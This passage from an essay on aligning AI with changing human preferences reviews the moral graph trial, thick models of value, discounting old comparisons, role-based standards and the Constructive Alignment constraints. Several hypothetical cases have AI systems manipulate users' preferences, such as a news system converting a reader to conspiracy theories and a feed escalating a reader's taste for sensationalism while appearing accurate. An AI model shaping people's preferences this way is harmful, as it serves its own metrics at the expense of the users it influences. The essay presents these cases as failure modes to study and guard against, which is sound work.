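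Klingefjord and colleagues tried the process on 500 Americans, chosen to be representative in age, sex and politics. Participants took a median of 15 minutes, and the resulting graph had 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop in which each value was judged wiser than the next. They report that 97% of participants arrived at a values card, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value didn't come out as wisest. Participants were also as likely to choose cards written for a different situation (38.3%) as for their own (38.2%). The researchers take this to mean that the values carry over to new situations, but the cards may instead be so agreeable that they suit almost any situation.

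These are good results for a process that asked people about abortion. But feeling well represented is another stated preference, and a language model helped to produce it. The researchers had GPT-4 write the stories so that each change would seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that the method is susceptible to the model's biases. A good writer can make a move from ambition to contentment look like growth, and probably the reverse too. It would be useful to reverse each story for half the participants. If participants approved of both directions, the arrows would mostly reflect how GPT-4 told the stories.

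Participants also said they came away with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. The interview may have uncovered values they already had, or it may have helped form those values. The paper concentrates on collecting and reconciling values and leaves the training method for later, so these figures don't show how a chatbot trained on the graph would treat anyone.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make the moral graph part of a larger programme. They argue that preference rankings mix people's values with habits, addictions and social pressure, and that lists of written principles can include slogans. They instead propose "thick models of value", which specify what can count as a value and what would make one value an improvement on another, but not which values people should have.

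They also want to change the institutions around AI. As they describe it, a user's desire for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric for a recommender, daily active users for the company and quarterly revenue for the market. One remedy they discuss is an intermediary that bargains for thousands of customers and pays AI companies according to how much those customers benefit, judged by their own values. This would help George's gambler, who couldn't bargain with every casino separately. But the intermediary would need a measure of benefit that a company can't raise by changing what its customers think is good for them.

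Edelman and colleagues cite the same 500-person trial as evidence that people accept such a process. In their own comparison of approaches, they describe thick models as "Still mostly theoretical". They also list as an open question how anyone could reliably tell whether an AI is helping a person think about her values or subtly manipulating her.

### Letting old answers fade

A less ambitious approach is to keep learning from comparisons but give less weight to old ones. Each answer counts in proportion to $\gamma^k$, where $k$ is its age in months and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. For the person who chose A over B 80% of the time in spring and 20% of the time six months later, each spring answer counts $\gamma^6$ times as much as each later one.

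| Monthly weight $\gamma$ | Weight on spring answers | Predicted choice of A | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 26% | 32% | −0.73 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 21% | −1.33 |

Her autumn answers alone would give a difference of −1.39. A low $\gamma$ brings the estimate close to that, but leaves the model less to learn from. If answers arrive at a steady rate, $\gamma = 0.8$ leaves about as much information as nine months of equally weighted answers, and $\gamma = 0.5$ about as much as three months.

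Engineers can choose $\gamma$ by checking which value best predicts the next month's comparisons. The right value probably differs from person to person, since Keswani and colleagues found that prediction errors grew with time mainly among people whose answers were unstable to begin with. Engineers can also model changes in preferences directly. *Constructive Alignment* mentions models from political science in which positions drift gradually, and others in which preferences switch abruptly from one pattern to another.

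All of these methods choose whatever best predicts what the person will say next, regardless of why she changed. If the natural Bob objected to conspiracy theories a year ago, then with $\gamma = 0.8$ his objections now have about 7% of the weight of the converted Bob's enthusiasm. Keeping the old answers at full weight would protect him, but it would also hold Gus to his old opinion of company. It might be better to show people their old answers. A music app that detects a sharp change could display the question, "In March you asked for less of this. Is that still what you want?" The user's reply would at least take her earlier view into account, though it would still reflect her current tastes.

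### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should aim to meet the standards appropriate to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, instead of targeting preferences. In their view, the people the system affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. A user's preferences can still matter within the role, much as a doctor considers a patient's preferences but doesn't choose prescriptions to get the best reviews.

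Standards for established roles separate Bob's case from Diana's without comparing anyone's past and future selves. Diana knew when she got a personal trainer that the job includes nudging tired clients off the couch. A news service's job doesn't include turning readers into conspiracy theorists, even if they are grateful afterwards. These standards also existed before the user first used the system, so one flattering conversation is unlikely to change them.

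A system would need a way to learn these standards. Edelman and colleagues describe research in which programs look for group behaviour that individual desires don't explain. For example, people at a bus stop wait their turn even though each would rather board first, which suggests a norm about queueing. Other programs simulate what the affected people would agree to if they could bargain. Such a simulation might help correct an AI moderator that bans minority users for reclaiming a slur, because its rule is hard to justify to the people it was meant to protect.

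The proposal is less helpful where there is no established role. An AI companion could be a friend, an entertainer or something like a therapist. Friends change each other's tastes without being expected to keep records or get consent, whereas therapists have strict rules about dependence. A company can therefore relax the standards its product has to meet by choosing which role to claim for it. Negotiating new standards with users would help, but it would mean asking them what they find acceptable, and people who have had an AI companion for years may accept things they would once have found disturbing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a philosophical case for role-based standards but don't test a system built on them.

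### Limiting how a person may change

*Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, accounts for how a person develops over time. It divides her preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments about who she is, and broad values. Second-order desires of the kind Frankfurt described belong to the third layer. The system tries to increase her well-being, as best it can estimate it, over a whole course of events $\tau$ from time 0 to time $T$, within certain limits.

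One limit is on inner conflict. If $D_{\text{coh}}$ measures how much the layers of her preferences $\theta_t$ disagree in situation $s_t$, and $\gamma$ now gives less weight to conflict further in the future, then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$$

Another is on later regret, where $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how dissatisfied she is with what happened when she looks back at the end:

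$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

The size of the shift in her preferences has a limit too. Let $\Delta_\theta(t)$ be the distance between the preferences she can be expected to have at time $t$ under the system's policy and under some baseline policy. Then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_\theta(t) \leq B \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_\theta(t) \leq \delta_{\max} \text{ for all } t$$

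The numbers on the right are tolerances that someone has to choose. Kanwal and Tran also require that the system not be expected to make her more mistaken about the facts her preferences depend on, and that it keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

The limit on regret uses $\theta_T$, the person's preferences at the end, which the system has helped to form. The converted Bob has no regrets, so the limit is satisfied. The limit on inner conflict has a similar weakness. A half-converted Bob would be conflicted and might well regret the conversion, but a fully converted Bob has no such conflict. Since people's second-order desires can change too, a system can satisfy both limits by changing someone completely.

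Protecting Bob therefore depends more on the other two limits. The limit on factual mistakes should protect him if the conspiracy theories are false and the system can tell. The limit on the size of shifts doesn't depend on his approval, but its formula has two problems. Kanwal and Tran intend $\delta_{\max}$ to restrict how fast someone's preferences change, but it restricts how far they are from the baseline at any moment. If $\delta_{\max}$ is 5, a system may shift her preferences 5 points overnight but not 6 points over ten years. The formula also compares expected preferences. A policy that is equally likely to make her 10 points more left-wing or 10 points more right-wing leaves the expectation unchanged, so it passes even if $\delta_{\max}$ is tiny. Developers could fix both problems by limiting the change from each step to the next and by comparing the whole range of likely outcomes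 instead of the average.

Kanwal and Tran's framework would still need a baseline. They suggest that a human tutor might serve for an educational system, and they accept that "no intervention" is a poor baseline for someone with an addiction. They present the framework as a sketch and report no experiment. They also leave open how to represent the layers, measure conflict and regret, and set the tolerances.

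### When ordinary preference learning is good enough

Many of these proposals haven't been tested on real people, so a developer could reasonably stick with ordinary reward learning and collect new comparisons often. Frequent updates could keep up with changing preferences, as estate agents keep up with house prices by updating their valuations. *Constructive Alignment* itself allows that simpler methods may be adequate for systems that have only limited, temporary influence on people.

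Frequent retraining works well when preferences change for outside reasons. If someone's taste moves by 0.1 points a month on a 10-point scale, a model refitted monthly is off by at most 0.1 points, while one refitted yearly can be off by 1.2.

Measuring preferences more often can make things worse when the system causes them to change. Suppose a woman likes headlines at 2 on a 10-point scale of sensationalism. Because of a small bias in the feedback, a news site always aims one point above the taste it last measured, and each month her taste moves halfway towards what she sees. If the site measures her taste once a year, it shows her headlines at 3, and by December her taste is about 3. If it measures every month, its target rises with her taste, which goes up by half a point a month and reaches 8 by December. The monthly model is never more than a point out, so it looks accurate by the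 usual measure.

The defence is therefore plausible for tasks where people knew roughly what they wanted beforehand and can check the result against something besides their own reaction. Examples include writing code that has to pass tests, transcribing a meeting, sorting spam, translating a manual or finding a cheap flight. A reward model may still learn the wrong thing about these tasks, but a mistake tends to show up as a failed test or a missed connection, and using the system probably won't make people prefer the bad result. Sharma and colleagues' data fit this pattern, since conversations that could lead people astray were much rarer in software development than in relationships and lifestyle.

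The defence is weakest for companions, personal advice, political news and endless feeds, where most of the evidence is the person's reaction and the system has months to influence that reaction. Creative work falls in between. *Constructive Alignment* cites research in which access to generative AI improved individuals' creative work but made the results less diverse, which may eventually change what people consider good writing.

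A general chatbot does all of these things, often for the same person, so the defence covers only some of its tasks. A developer could train freely on ratings of code but leave out, or check much more carefully, ratings of advice about someone's marriage. Some conversations will be hard to sort. A woman who asks for help with the grammar in an email to her sister may also be trying to find out whether she was right to be angry, and her thumbs-up could be for either.
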